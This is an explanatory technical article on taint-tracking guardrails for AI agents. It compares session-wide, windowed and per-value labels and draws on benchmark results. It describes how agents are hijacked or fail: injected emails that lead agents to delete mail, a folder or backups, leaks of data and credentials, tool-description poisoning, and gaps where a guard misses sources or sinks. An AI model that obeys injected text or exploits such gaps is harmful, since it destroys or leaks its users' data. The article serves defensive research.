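# Taint tracking in AI agent guardrails: whole-session labels, recent-event windows and data-derivation tracking

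## How untrusted text can steer an agent, and what taint tracking records

Taint tracking is a computer-security technique that marks data from an untrusted origin, carries the mark along as a program copies and combines that data, and checks for the mark before the program does something dangerous. Programmers have long used it to keep input from strangers out of system commands and to catch private data leaving a phone. More recently, security researchers have applied it to AI agents, in which a language model chooses and calls software tools, such as an email client or a command line, on a user's behalf. If an agent reads a stranger's email and can also delete files, the stranger may be able to make it delete them. For agents, the mark, called taint, means that an untrusted party may have written or influenced the data, and code outside the model uses it to decide whether to allow an action.

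Designs differ in what they mark as untrusted and for how long. Session taint marks the whole session as untrusted from the first untrusted read onward. Windowed taint counts an untrusted read only while it is recent, for example within the last ten events. Data-derivation tracking marks each piece of data separately and judges an action by the marks on the data used to produce it. The choice determines which legitimate actions the guardrail blocks and which attacks it misses.

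### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents run. A developer writes a system message with general instructions, and a user states a task. The application sends both to the model with a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

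The model only requests a tool call, and the application carries it out, so a check can run between the request and its execution. On every pass, the application turns the history into a single string of text, so an email that the agent has just opened reaches the model in the same string as the user's request.

Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparison with databases. An attacker who types a database command into a web form can sometimes get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance so that the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next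 token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can label parts of the prompt as data and train the model to give them less authority, but this produces only a learned tendency, which the right wording may overcome.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the agent writes text where the agent will later read it, and the model treats some of that text as an instruction. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) gives an example from the company's tests of a browser agent. A tester sent an email claiming that the mailbox needed clearing out for security reasons. When the agent processed the inbox, it deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. Anthropic's newer defences stopped this particular attack, and the company has since reported significant progress against an attacker that combines many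 known techniques.

The weakness also exists outside the laboratory, in products people use. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) documents a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let one crafted email leak company data with no action by the user, despite a classifier Microsoft had built to catch such messages. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June (Willison, 2025). In October 2026 the security vendor Barracuda described phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, but it did not say how widespread the campaign was (*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Infosecurity Magazine).

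Filters and training lower the risk, but an attacker can adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attack success against the majority had originally been reported as near zero. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training the company's browser agent on attacks found by an automated attacker, but OpenAI still expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, again called it unsolved in June 2026, in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. David C advises assuming that the model can be fooled and relying mainly on ordinary deterministic code that limits what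 the agent can do, and taint tracking is one way to write that code.

### Sources, sinks and labels

A source is a tool or channel that brings in content an attacker could have written, such as a web fetch or an inbox read. A sink is a privileged action that needs a check before it runs, such as sending mail or running a command. The guard is code outside the model that records labels and decides whether to allow each requested call, block it or escalate it to a person. A label is the trust level or secrecy level of a piece of data, a message or a whole session.

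For trust, two values are enough to begin with, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Costa and colleagues order them T ⊑ U, with trusted *below* untrusted. That looks upside down at first, but the order shows the direction in which information may flow freely. Trusted data can go into an untrusted document without harm to anyone's trust in that document, whereas untrusted data going into a trusted document is exactly what the guard has to notice. The rule for combining data, called the join and written ⊔, takes the higher of the two labels:

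- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

Anything that draws on both trusted and untrusted data is labelled untrusted (U), even a fifty-page report with one paragraph from a public website. The label doesn't indicate whether the text is malicious, so a harmless newsletter gets the same one as an attack. The method is attractive because the guard doesn't need to recognise attacks, but for the same reason it will sometimes stop harmless actions.

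A tool can label its whole result or each field separately. Labels are harder to track through a language model. In ordinary code, a tracker can determine which inputs went into which output, but any token of a model's prompt may have affected any token of its response, and no one can yet reliably tell which ones did. Costa and colleagues therefore give every model response the join of the labels on everything in the prompt, and accept that this may be too cautious. If the prompt contains the full history, a single untrusted email makes every later response untrusted. The spread of untrusted labels until nearly every action needs approval is called label creep.

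### Integrity and confidentiality

The labels T and U describe integrity, or who could have influenced the data. Confidentiality, or who may see the data, has its own basic labels, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high), with L ⊑ H. The join again takes the higher label, so a summary of one public and one secret file is secret.

The difference is clearer when labels name people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Chloe may read a text that draws on both, because the join for readers is the *intersection* of the two groups. If the same groups could write to the documents, all four people might have influenced the combined text, because the join for writers is the *union*.

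A full label records both whether data is trusted and whether it is secret. In Costa and colleagues' examples, a search of a company database returns trusted, secret data, and a search of the public web returns untrusted, public data. A private letter from a stranger would be both untrusted and secret.

Each part supports its own check. An integrity policy allows a consequential action only if trusted data produced it, and a confidentiality policy allows data out through a channel only if everyone on that channel may read it. Costa and colleagues point out that the confidentiality check alone limits what an attacker can extract but does not stop the attacker from steering the agent through prompt injection. For example, it does not prevent the agent from deleting a folder, because deletion reveals nothing to anybody. The integrity check alone can allow leaks. If a user has the agent send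 a secret file to the wrong person, the guard treats the disclosure as intended as long as only trusted text shaped the request. The debate over session taint, windowed taint and data-derivation tracking is mostly about integrity.

### Copied data and control influence

Untrusted text can affect an action by becoming part of it. For example, an agent might read an email, copy an address from it and send a message to that address. A tracker that follows values can detect this because the address appears in both the email and the tool call.

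Untrusted text can also change *which* action the agent takes without any of that text appearing in the call, which is known as control influence. If an email leads the agent to delete a folder whose name the agent already knew, every character of the deletion command may come from trusted data. In the agent's log, the call looks like one the user might have wanted.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* and add a subtler case. An injected instruction can select the agent's action, and data can flow into an argument where it does not belong, but adversarial content can also bias the agent's judgement without giving any instruction. Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a higher score because the paper contains praise for itself. They require that the agent's decision stay the same when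 the material includes an addition that does not change the correct answer. They write this as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J is the decision, q is the user's query, d is the material the agent has to read, and δ is the addition. A taint label can record that the review drew on untrusted material, which the task required, but it cannot establish that the decision meets this requirement.

Logs can also fail to record control influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording agent runs, separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that influenced it, and notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A record of content alone would not link the email to the deleted folder; the log must also keep what the model had in its context when it chose to delete the folder.

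Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop has a property called explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of steps, changing only the secret data does not change what an outsider can observe. This covers direct flows of data but not what the outsider learns from which steps the agent took, so some information can still leak through the order of the tool calls. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent that leak, but they judge it too restrictive because in practice it would mean banning every publicly visible write after any read that might touch a secret. The proof concerns secrecy. The loop does somewhat better on integrity because it labels each call as well as its arguments, and the call inherits the label of whatever the model had read when it chose to make it.

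### Where the idea comes from

Most of these ideas are about fifty years old. In the mid-1970s, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation described a low-water-mark rule, under which a process that reads a low-integrity file drops to that file's level and can no longer write to anything above it. David C quotes almost the same rule for language models, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes a party's information should keep only that party's privileges. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper on secure information flow gave the rules for combining labels, which form a lattice, so that a result takes the least upper bound of the labels on its inputs. Perl brought a version of taint tracking into everyday use with its taint mode, in which the interpreter marks input from outside the program and stops the program if that input reaches a system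 command, unless the programmer has first extracted the acceptable part with a pattern match. This extraction is an early form of endorsement, which lets untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose. TaintDroid, a 2010 research system for Android phones, applied the same approach to confidentiality by marking data such as the phone's location and checking for it at the network connection. Perl and TaintDroid both follow copied data and largely ignore control influence. In Perl, for example, a program can test a tainted value, use the result to choose between two fixed strings, and get an untainted string.

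### Three conditions for blocking a sink

Number the events of a session from 1, and suppose that at event t the planning model, the language model that chooses the agent's tool calls, requests a sink. The designs block the call under these conditions:

- **Session taint:** some event before t was an untrusted read.
- **Windowed taint:** some event from t − N to t − 1 was an untrusted read, where N is the length of the window. A designer can also measure the window in turns or minutes.
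- **Data-derivation tracking:** the call itself has the label U, or an argument that the policy requires to be trusted has the label U.

In each case the guard may ask a person to approve the call in place of blocking it outright.

Windowed taint blocks only calls that session taint would also block, and the two rules are identical once the window reaches back to the start of the session. Both need only an ordered list of events with the untrusted reads marked, not the contents of the call.

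Data-derivation tracking needs labels on values and a rule for every step that transforms them. The policy can then apply different rules to different arguments of a tool call. FIDES, the agent design that Costa and colleagues build on their labels, can require that trusted data determine a message's recipient while allowing untrusted text, such as a summary of a web search, in the body.

The third condition can give the same answer as the first. If the planning model reads the email directly and the guard labels each response with the join of the labels in the whole history, every later call has the label U and the guard blocks whatever session taint would block. To benefit from per-value labels, a designer has to keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context or estimate which parts of the context influenced the call.

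### An example trace

One short session can test all three rules. A user asks an agent to go through new mail, finish a weekly report and send it to a colleague, Ana.

| Event | What the agent does | What bears on the guard's decision |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Receives the user's request | Trusted |
| e2 | Reads an external email that carries hidden instructions | Untrusted read |
| e3 | Summarises the email | No new read, but the summary is untrusted by the join rule |
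| e4 | Fetches a public web page | Untrusted read, although the page is harmless |
| e5–e9 | Reads and edits the user's local files, including the report | Trusted |
| e10 | Sends the weekly report to Ana | The user asked for this |
| e11 | Sends the report to an address copied from the email | Copied data in the recipient argument |
| e12 | Deletes a backup folder because the email prompted it | Control influence; no text from the email appears in the call |

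This example assumes that the report contains nothing from the email or the web page, and that the agent learned the backup folder's path from its local reads. A good guard then allows e10 and stops e11 and e12. Stopping e10 would be a false block, in which the guard prevents a legitimate action. Letting e11 or e12 run would be a missed flow, in which an action driven by untrusted content gets past the guard.

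The last three events, e10 to e12, are hard to tell apart with simple checks. A list of permitted tools cannot separate e10 from e11, since both use the same tool to send the same report and only the recipient differs. Inspecting the arguments doesn't help with e12, because everything in the call comes from trusted files. The windowed rule depends on how far back the untrusted text is. At e10, the email is eight events back and the web page is six; at e12, they are ten and eight events back. Attempted calls count as events even when the guard blocks them, so e12 is the twelfth event whether or not e10 and e11 were blocked.

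### AgentDojo

Several systems that use these ideas report results on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The original version of this benchmark has four simulated environments (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Some user tasks need as many as 18 tool calls. Each user task is paired with every attacker goal in its environment, which gives 629 security cases. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attacker's text is placed where outsiders could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, fixed code checks the environment to see, for example, whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge because an injection could fool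 it too. They report three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present, and false blocks lower it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

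## Deciding what counts as untrusted and which actions to guard

In the example trace, the email and the web page were already labeled as untrusted, and sending and deleting as privileged. In a real deployment, a developer using any of the three designs first has to decide how to label incoming data, which tool calls to check, and where in the system to run the check.

### Labels for a tool, a result or a field

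The simplest way to decide what counts as untrusted is to label whole tools. If an inbox reader is labeled untrusted, everything it returns is treated as untrusted, so a message from a colleague restricts the agent as much as one from a stranger.

A finer approach is to label each result. A wrapper, a small piece of code around the tool, can check who sent a message and label the result accordingly. This works well if the tool returns one message at a time. If it returns the ten latest messages as a single result, one message from an untrusted sender makes the whole result untrusted under the join rule.

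Labeling individual fields avoids this problem. The wrapper can mark a stranger's subject line and message body as untrusted while trusting the arrival time, which the user's own mail server recorded. FIDES supports all of these levels. Tools usually return structured data with nested fields, and Costa and colleagues add a metadata field that can hold a label at any point in that structure. Each label covers everything beneath it, so a label at the top covers the whole result and one lower down covers a single field.

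Labelling by sender requires some care because a message from a genuine address can still contain unsafe text, as when a colleague forwards a stranger's message. Mail servers can use a standard called DMARC to check that a message comes from the domain in its sender address, and Costa and colleagues mention addresses checked this way as data that a guard could reasonably trust. But an attacker can register a domain that looks like the company's and pass the DMARC check for that domain. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, ran ten difficult injection tasks against Anthropic's models with the default safety classifiers switched off. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 failed two, both involving a lookalike sender, and sent a sales report to the impostor. A wrapper that compares the full address with the user's contact list would avoid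 this mistake.

For their tests on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, rather than labeling by sender. This gives a clear baseline, but it also gives the guard a complete list of where attacks will appear, which no deployed guard has. Their results therefore show how well FIDES works when the labels are correct.

Seip and colleagues count part of a page as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. This rule can be applied without knowing the attacks. It covers even the time on a forum post, because the poster chose when to post. A timestamp could hardly carry an instruction, so the rule is stricter than necessary, but two people applying it are likely to agree.

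### Who supplies the labels

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to separate programs called tool servers. Third parties write many of these servers, so the person deploying the agent may know little about what a tool reads.

Ntousakis's master's thesis at Brown University, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026), presents SAMOS, a system in which tool developers supply the labels and administrators can add or change them. Each tool has two labels, both set to "high" or "low": one for whether it reads confidential data and one for whether it writes to confidential places. Optional annotations list the network addresses, files, environment variables, programs and software libraries that the tool needs. Ntousakis acknowledges that manual labelling may be inconsistent between deployments and that two levels may be too few for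 complex uses.

A tool that reads both public and private code repositories has the same problem as the mixed inbox, because no single label fits it. Ntousakis suggests that the developer either change the tool's code so that it reports the repository's status with each result, or split it into one tool for public files and another for private ones. Splitting it gives each tool a fixed label, but the model then has to pick the right tool.

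SAMOS labels data by how secret it is, but its main example is a prompt injection. An agent reads a public bug report containing an attacker's instructions, then tries to open a private repository. SAMOS blocks the second read because the session has already taken in public data. This treats "public" as meaning "anyone could have written this", which is reasonable for bug reports on an open project but not for a company's published manual, which is public yet trustworthy.

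Labels from a tool server are only as reliable as the server. Ntousakis assumes that tools behave correctly, and Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. If a server fetches web pages and labels them trusted, by mistake or on purpose, the guard doesn't record the read as untrusted. An administrator can limit the damage by treating every new server as untrusted and accepting a server's labels only where they make the policy stricter.

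A malicious server can also attack before the agent calls any tool, because the model reads the descriptions of available tools at the start of a session. In a tool poisoning attack, the server puts instructions for the model in a description. *PrISM* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, combines strict taint tracking for integrity with a detector for poisoned descriptions. The best-value model tested as a detector, GPT-5.4-mini, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.985, where 1 means perfect separation of poisoned from clean descriptions and 0.5 means chance. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injection tests, PrISM reduced the worst-case attack success rate from 67.75% to 0.13%, but the agent could do less on its own. The detector can still miss a poisoned description, so administrators have reason to review descriptions before connecting a new server.

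### Sinks that are hard to classify

A tool call needs a check if an attacker could gain from it. Sending mail and deleting files clearly qualify, but web fetches, shell commands, file writes and mouse clicks are harder to classify. FIDES does not check the agent's final answer to the user by default, although Costa and colleagues note that a developer can move the check earlier where answers matter.

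A web fetch is a sink as well as a source, even if a tool list classifies it as "read-only", because the agent sends the page's address to a server and the address can contain data. Costa and colleagues note that even a web search may have effects that outsiders can observe, such as an entry in a site's visitor statistics. The guard therefore has to check the address for secret data before the agent sends the request, and then label the returned page as untrusted.

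A shell runs text commands on the computer, so a single tool can install software, delete files or contact a server. Blocking the shell after any untrusted read would stop most programming work. Seip and colleagues instead use ordinary code to split a command taken from untrusted text into parts, such as the program, its options and the files or packages it acts on. The program has to fit the kind of action that the planning model requested, and each remaining part has to pass its own check. The code rejects anything it cannot analyse, including loops and unknown programs. The researchers chose this method because no rule about permitted characters could allow a command that installs a package but block one that deletes a bank statement. Shell commands can also bring in untrusted text, so the output of a command that downloads a page needs the same label that the web fetch tool would have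 given it.

Writing a text file can be risky because agents later read some files as instructions. Programming agents commonly load files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md at the start of a session. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined such files in 64 popular software projects and found that 64% of the 2,116 statements in them were directions on what the agent should do or avoid. An attacker who gets a sentence into one of these files can influence sessions that never read the web page it came from. The guard can treat writes to these files as privileged, or it can store the untrusted label with the file so that a later session inherits the label.

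The effect of a click depends on what is on the screen at that position. The same click request may press a toolbar button or follow a link that an attacker posted, so the guard needs labels for regions of the screen.

### Labelling regions of a screen

Some agents operate a computer by processing screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Seip and colleagues built a guarded agent of this kind, called SA-CUA. It starts from a screenshot with the page content hidden and uncovers only the regions its rules classify as trusted. The browser's menus and address bar always stay visible. The planning model works from this partly hidden image, while a quarantined model receives the full screenshot and returns limited answers.

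The rules rely on the accessibility tree, a description of the items on the screen that also serves screen readers. For each type of page, a language model proposes which parts of the tree to trust. The model receives the page's structure but not its words, because SA-CUA first replaces each piece of text with its length. A later check reads the text but can only remove a rule, so an attacker's words cannot make SA-CUA trust more of the page. If the accessibility tree omits an item, that item stays hidden.

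The guard then treats a click's coordinates as trusted only if they fall inside a trusted region. It blocks clicks and typing anywhere else but does not restrict scrolling.

Seip and colleagues checked the labels against 160 screens they had labelled by hand, from 18 websites and 13 desktop applications. SA-CUA hid all of the untrusted free text. On the web pages, untrusted content masking, an earlier method that shows everything except the parts marked as untrusted, left 44.1% or 36.7% of that text visible, depending on the model that produced the rules. However, it hid only about 5% of the trusted items, while SA-CUA hid 76.9% or 56.3%.

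This caution protected the agent but made it less useful. In 65 tasks where the attacker's text was mixed with material the agent needed, attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent in 46.2% or 38.5% of tasks, depending on the planning model, and never against SA-CUA. On 99 web tasks with no attack, SA-CUA completed about half, compared with just over 90% for the unprotected agent. The results also depend on the user having listed the trusted websites and contacts, and on nobody having broken into those sites. SA-CUA does not guarantee confidentiality, so it could still post private information in public.

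### Where the guard runs

A guard can run inside the agent framework, at a gateway between the agent and its tool servers, or in the operating system. The guard's location determines which events it can observe.

| Location | What the guard can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework (FIDES) | The conversation history, each tool call, and labels on individual values | What a program does after a tool starts it |
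| Gateway (SAMOS, PrISM) | Calls to tool servers, with their arguments and results | Tools that bypass the gateway, and how the model produced an argument |
| Operating system (ActPlane) | Programs starting, files opening and network connections, including those that a script causes | The meaning of file contents, harmful chat messages, and changes inside a remote service |

A guard in the framework can get the most detail about data. FIDES can record that an email address came from a particular message and keep the message itself out of the planning model's context. To get this detail, the developer has to build or modify the agent, and the guard can't monitor what a tool does once it starts running. If the agent writes a script and runs it ten steps later, the guard receives only a request to run a file.

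A gateway needs fewer changes. With SAMOS, the user lists the gateway in the agent's settings in place of the individual tool servers, and every call to those servers passes through it. This suits applications whose code the user cannot change. However, an application may have a built-in shell or browser that does not use MCP, and the gateway cannot record what those tools read or do. It also receives each argument as finished text, with no record of which parts of the conversation the model drew on. SAMOS therefore keeps one label for the whole session.

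ActPlane, built by Zheng and colleagues, works inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It attaches labels to running programs, files and network endpoints, and copies the labels when one program starts another, reads or writes a file, or opens a connection. For example, a program that reads a file of passwords acquires that file's label, and a rule can then stop the program from connecting to an outside server, whether the agent makes the connection directly or through a script. Rules can also require events to happen in a certain order, such as running tests before saving a software change. ActPlane can block an operation before it happens or end the program afterwards, but only blocking is enough for an irreversible action.

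Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with guards that check tool calls, using 38 rules from real software projects and 190 recorded agent runs. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the rule violations, against 34–40% for three alternatives, including FIDES. The systems performed similarly when the agent broke a rule directly, but the alternatives detected almost nothing when a harmless-looking file or command hid the forbidden operation. These results show that a guard at the tool call can miss what happens afterwards. However, the researchers designed the test to include hidden operations, and most of the rules concern good programming practice, so the figures do not measure resistance to prompt injection.

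A second test used 361 workplace tasks that invited unsafe behaviour. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them; with it, 28 unsafe cases remained. The remaining failures included harmful messages, harmful text inside files, and changes made inside a separate service, none of which produced an operation that ActPlane could recognise. ActPlane intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. It added 1.9% to the running time of a replay of agent activity and at most 8.4% to that of a demanding software build.

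The operating system can label a program that connects to the mail server, but it cannot distinguish a colleague's message in the mixed inbox from a stranger's. Once the agent's main program has the label, every program it starts afterwards inherits it, much as in session taint. A developer who needs both field-level labels and a way to see what scripts do therefore has to combine a guard in the framework with one in the operating system.

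### A guard with an unregistered source

A guard can run in the right place and still fail because its list of sources is incomplete. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from confidentiality. Its tests, which involve no attacker, place fake passwords and access keys where an agent will come across them during ordinary work, then check whether the agent copies them elsewhere. Because every fake credential is a unique string, a program can find copies by exact matching, but it misses any that the agent has encoded or paraphrased.

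Li and colleagues tested a guard that stopped write calls containing marked credentials. They ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 387 cells, each pairing one task with one version of the test environment, and compared the results with an earlier run of the same cells without a guard. A write tool or other sink received a credential in 40.1% of the unguarded cells and 4.7% of the guarded ones.

Of the nine kinds of task, only the one that copies information from a website to a local file or database still had failures, with 18 in total and a failure rate of 46.2%. In these tasks the credentials could also arrive through a separate web fetch tool, whose responses nobody had registered as a source.

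The fall from 40.1% to 4.7% can't be attributed to the guard alone, because the two runs took place about three months apart on different versions of the test code, and the task wording differed in 345 of the 387 pairs. Li and colleagues call the result an observed historical difference and place more weight on a smaller test, in which they ran the agent with and without the guard on the same day with identical wording. That test covered 39 pairs, all website tasks, and the failure rate fell from 79.5% to 51.3%. The agent completed about as many tasks with the guard as without it, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate drop in task completion.

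Li and colleagues made much broader claims in the version of the paper they submitted for review. They described applying a simulated guard to 3,615 recorded runs from five models. They reported that unsafe writes fell to zero for four of the five and that the guard did not reduce the agent's usefulness on tasks that could be completed without copying a credential. They have since withdrawn these claims, along with the description of the test as a simulation, because they could find no data or code that reproduced the figures. The remaining evidence comes from real runs of a single model.

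The missing source would have caused the same problem in any of the three designs. If nobody had registered the inbox or the web fetch as a source in the example trace, session taint would record no untrusted read before e11 or e12, and neither would windowed taint with a window of any length. Data-derivation tracking would correctly follow the copied address from the email to the outgoing message, but the address would be labelled T throughout. All three guards would let the agent send the report to the attacker and delete the backup folder.

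## Marking the whole session after the first untrusted read

With session taint, the guard only needs to record whether the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. Restricting every sink after the first such read protects well against steering, including control influence, but also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

### The basic planner in FIDES

Before adding the features that distinguish FIDES, such as hiding untrusted data from the planning model, Costa and colleagues define a basic planner that works this way. A planner here is ordinary code that receives each new message and decides whether to query the model, run a tool or finish. The basic planner stores the conversation history and one label for all of it, the context label. It handles a tool call in these steps:

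1. A new message arrives, such as the user's request or a tool's result. The planner adds it to the history and changes the context label from ℓ to ℓ ⊔ m, where m is the label of the new message.
2. The planner sends the history to the model. The response inherits the context label.
3. If the response requests a tool call, the call and all its arguments inherit the response's label.
4. The guard joins the labels of the call and its arguments, and allows a consequential action only if the result is T.
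5. If the tool runs, its result takes the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool read. Data that the tool writes gets the same label.

The call and its arguments all receive the same label, so the check in step 4 only tests whether the context label is still T. That label can change only once, from T to U. In the formal version of the loop, a failed check ends the run. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead returned a refusal to the model so that the agent could continue with other parts of the task.

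Reading trusted data after an untrusted read does not restore the session's trust. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* for a guard whose labels also list who may read the data. With 20 possible readers and two trust levels, a session can become more restricted at most 21 times, and further reading never lifts a restriction.

### Why the rule catches control influence

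Session taint treats everything in the context as a possible influence on the next call, without examining how the model used the text. It therefore covers both copied data and control influence, which *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls explicit and implicit propagation.

This leaves no missed flows. If the model requests a sink while the context label is T, no message in the history came from an untrusted source. Different attacker text in an email or on a web page would have left the history unchanged, and the model would have chosen its next call from the same input, so the attacker had no influence on that call. This reasoning no longer holds after the first untrusted read, so the guard requires approval for every later sink call.

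The argument depends on a complete list of sources. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted by default. If a user pastes a stranger's letter into the request, the session starts with attacker-written text labelled T, unless the developer has set a different label. Labels for whole categories of data can also be wrong. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's tool server marks content from public code repositories as untrusted and from private ones as trusted. An outsider's bug report therefore becomes trusted when an employee copies it into a private repository.

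The guard also has to check every sink. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced a version of FIDES for the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Kravchenko and colleagues tested a configuration of it that tracked labels and enforced checks at sinks, but their policy left the path from the agent's memory to the user unchecked, so the labels could not block attacks there. When prompts encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in data, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded.

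Checking only the session's current label can fail when a tool reads and acts in a single call. One of Kravchenko and colleagues' test workflows includes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in the same step. Under such a check, the email would go out before the ledger changed the session's label. Their guard, APPA, instead checks the label that the session would have after the call. It then checks the actual result before the model receives it, in case the tool returned something its developer had not declared.

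Finally, anything influenced by untrusted data must keep its label when it leaves the session. The basic planner labels stored data during a run, but *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels when the run ends. If an agent saves a note after reading an attacker's email, a later session may treat that note as trusted.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only sinks. A stranger's email can still distort the summary the agent shows its user, and a model can misunderstand a request even without an attacker.

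### The example trace under session taint

In the example trace, the external email at e2 makes the session untrusted before the agent requests any sink, so the guard blocks e10, e11 and e12. This stops both attacks but also stops the report that the user wanted Ana to have, so there is one false block and no missed flow. The web page at e4 makes no difference here, but if the agent had never opened the email, the guard would have blocked the same three calls because of that harmless page.

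The false block at e10 has some justification. The agent edited the report at e5–e9, after reading the email, so the email could have affected what the agent wrote. The example assumes that it didn't, but the guard has no way to check.

The agent could have avoided the false block by finishing and sending the report before opening the mail. The context label would still have been T, so the guard would have let the report go to Ana. It would then have blocked the two attacks as before, making all three decisions correct. This order does not weaken security, because an email cannot influence a decision that the agent made before reading it.

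Reordering works only when the action doesn't depend on the untrusted material. If Ana's report has to include figures from that morning's external mail, the agent must read the mail first. Agents also read data they don't need. In one AgentDojo task that Costa and colleagues examined, the user had named the Slack channel to use, but the agent requested a list of all channels anyway. The list contained untrusted data, which lowered the session's trust level for no benefit.

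### How quickly label creep sets in

A simple invented model shows how fast a session becomes untrusted. Suppose each event is an untrusted read with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that n events in a row contain no untrusted read is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that the session is untrusted after n events is:

P(n) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Probability of an untrusted read (q) | After 5 events | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
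|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

At q = 0.2, the first untrusted read comes at the fifth event on average. In a 20-event session, the chance that an untrusted read precedes a sink is about 75% if the sink falls at a random point and nearly 99% if it comes last. The higher figure is more realistic for many tasks, because agents often gather information first and act at the end.

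In real sessions, the timing of the first untrusted read varies. An agent that sorts incoming mail reads untrusted text almost immediately, so it is restricted for nearly the whole session. An agent that works on a company's own files might go for hours without such a read, then be restricted for the rest of the session after one web search. *AgentKernel* (2026), which considers what agents save to memory, calls session-level labels sound but "unusable" for this reason.

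### Measured effects on tasks and approvals

Costa and colleagues measured how much policy checks hurt the basic planner's performance by running it on AgentDojo's user tasks with and without the checks, with no attack present. The planner used GPT-4o, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Environment | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% |
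| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

The travel tasks were not hurt because the policy lets many of their tools run after an untrusted read, as long as the tools reveal nothing secret. The small rise there is within the normal variation between runs. The banking tasks did much worse because many of them ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example by scheduling a payment. The user wants the agent to follow those instructions, but an outsider could have changed the file, so reading it blocks the payment.

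The checks reduced the number of successful injections against the basic planner from 152 to zero. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted 20 successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and excluded them. In some cases, the benchmark recorded a success even though the guard had blocked the attacker's call. In others, the policy permitted the action, such as sending a Slack message without links, or the attacker altered some text without changing what the agent did. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though attackers could still affect things the policy didn't protect.

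A product would more often ask for approval than refuse outright. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted how many approvals AgentDojo's tasks would require with the model o3-mini. An agent that asked about every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals in total across the tasks it completed, averaged over five runs. With a context label, it needed approval only after an untrusted read, and the total fell to 32.4 with no loss in completed tasks. The share of tasks completed without any approval rose from 24.3% to 35.5%. FIDES's full planner reduced approvals further.

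In these results, session taint causes about a third fewer interruptions than asking for approval of everything, though more than letting the agent run unchecked. The count of interruptions assumes that people approve every legitimate call and reject every injected one, so it doesn't measure how accurately they respond.

A context label saved almost no approvals on websites. Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent works on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Posts by other users appear throughout these sites, so the agent with a context label needed approval for every consequential action, as did the agent without one. Depending on the model and the site, the agent without labels needed between 1 and 3.65 approvals per task on average to post a comment or upvote a post.

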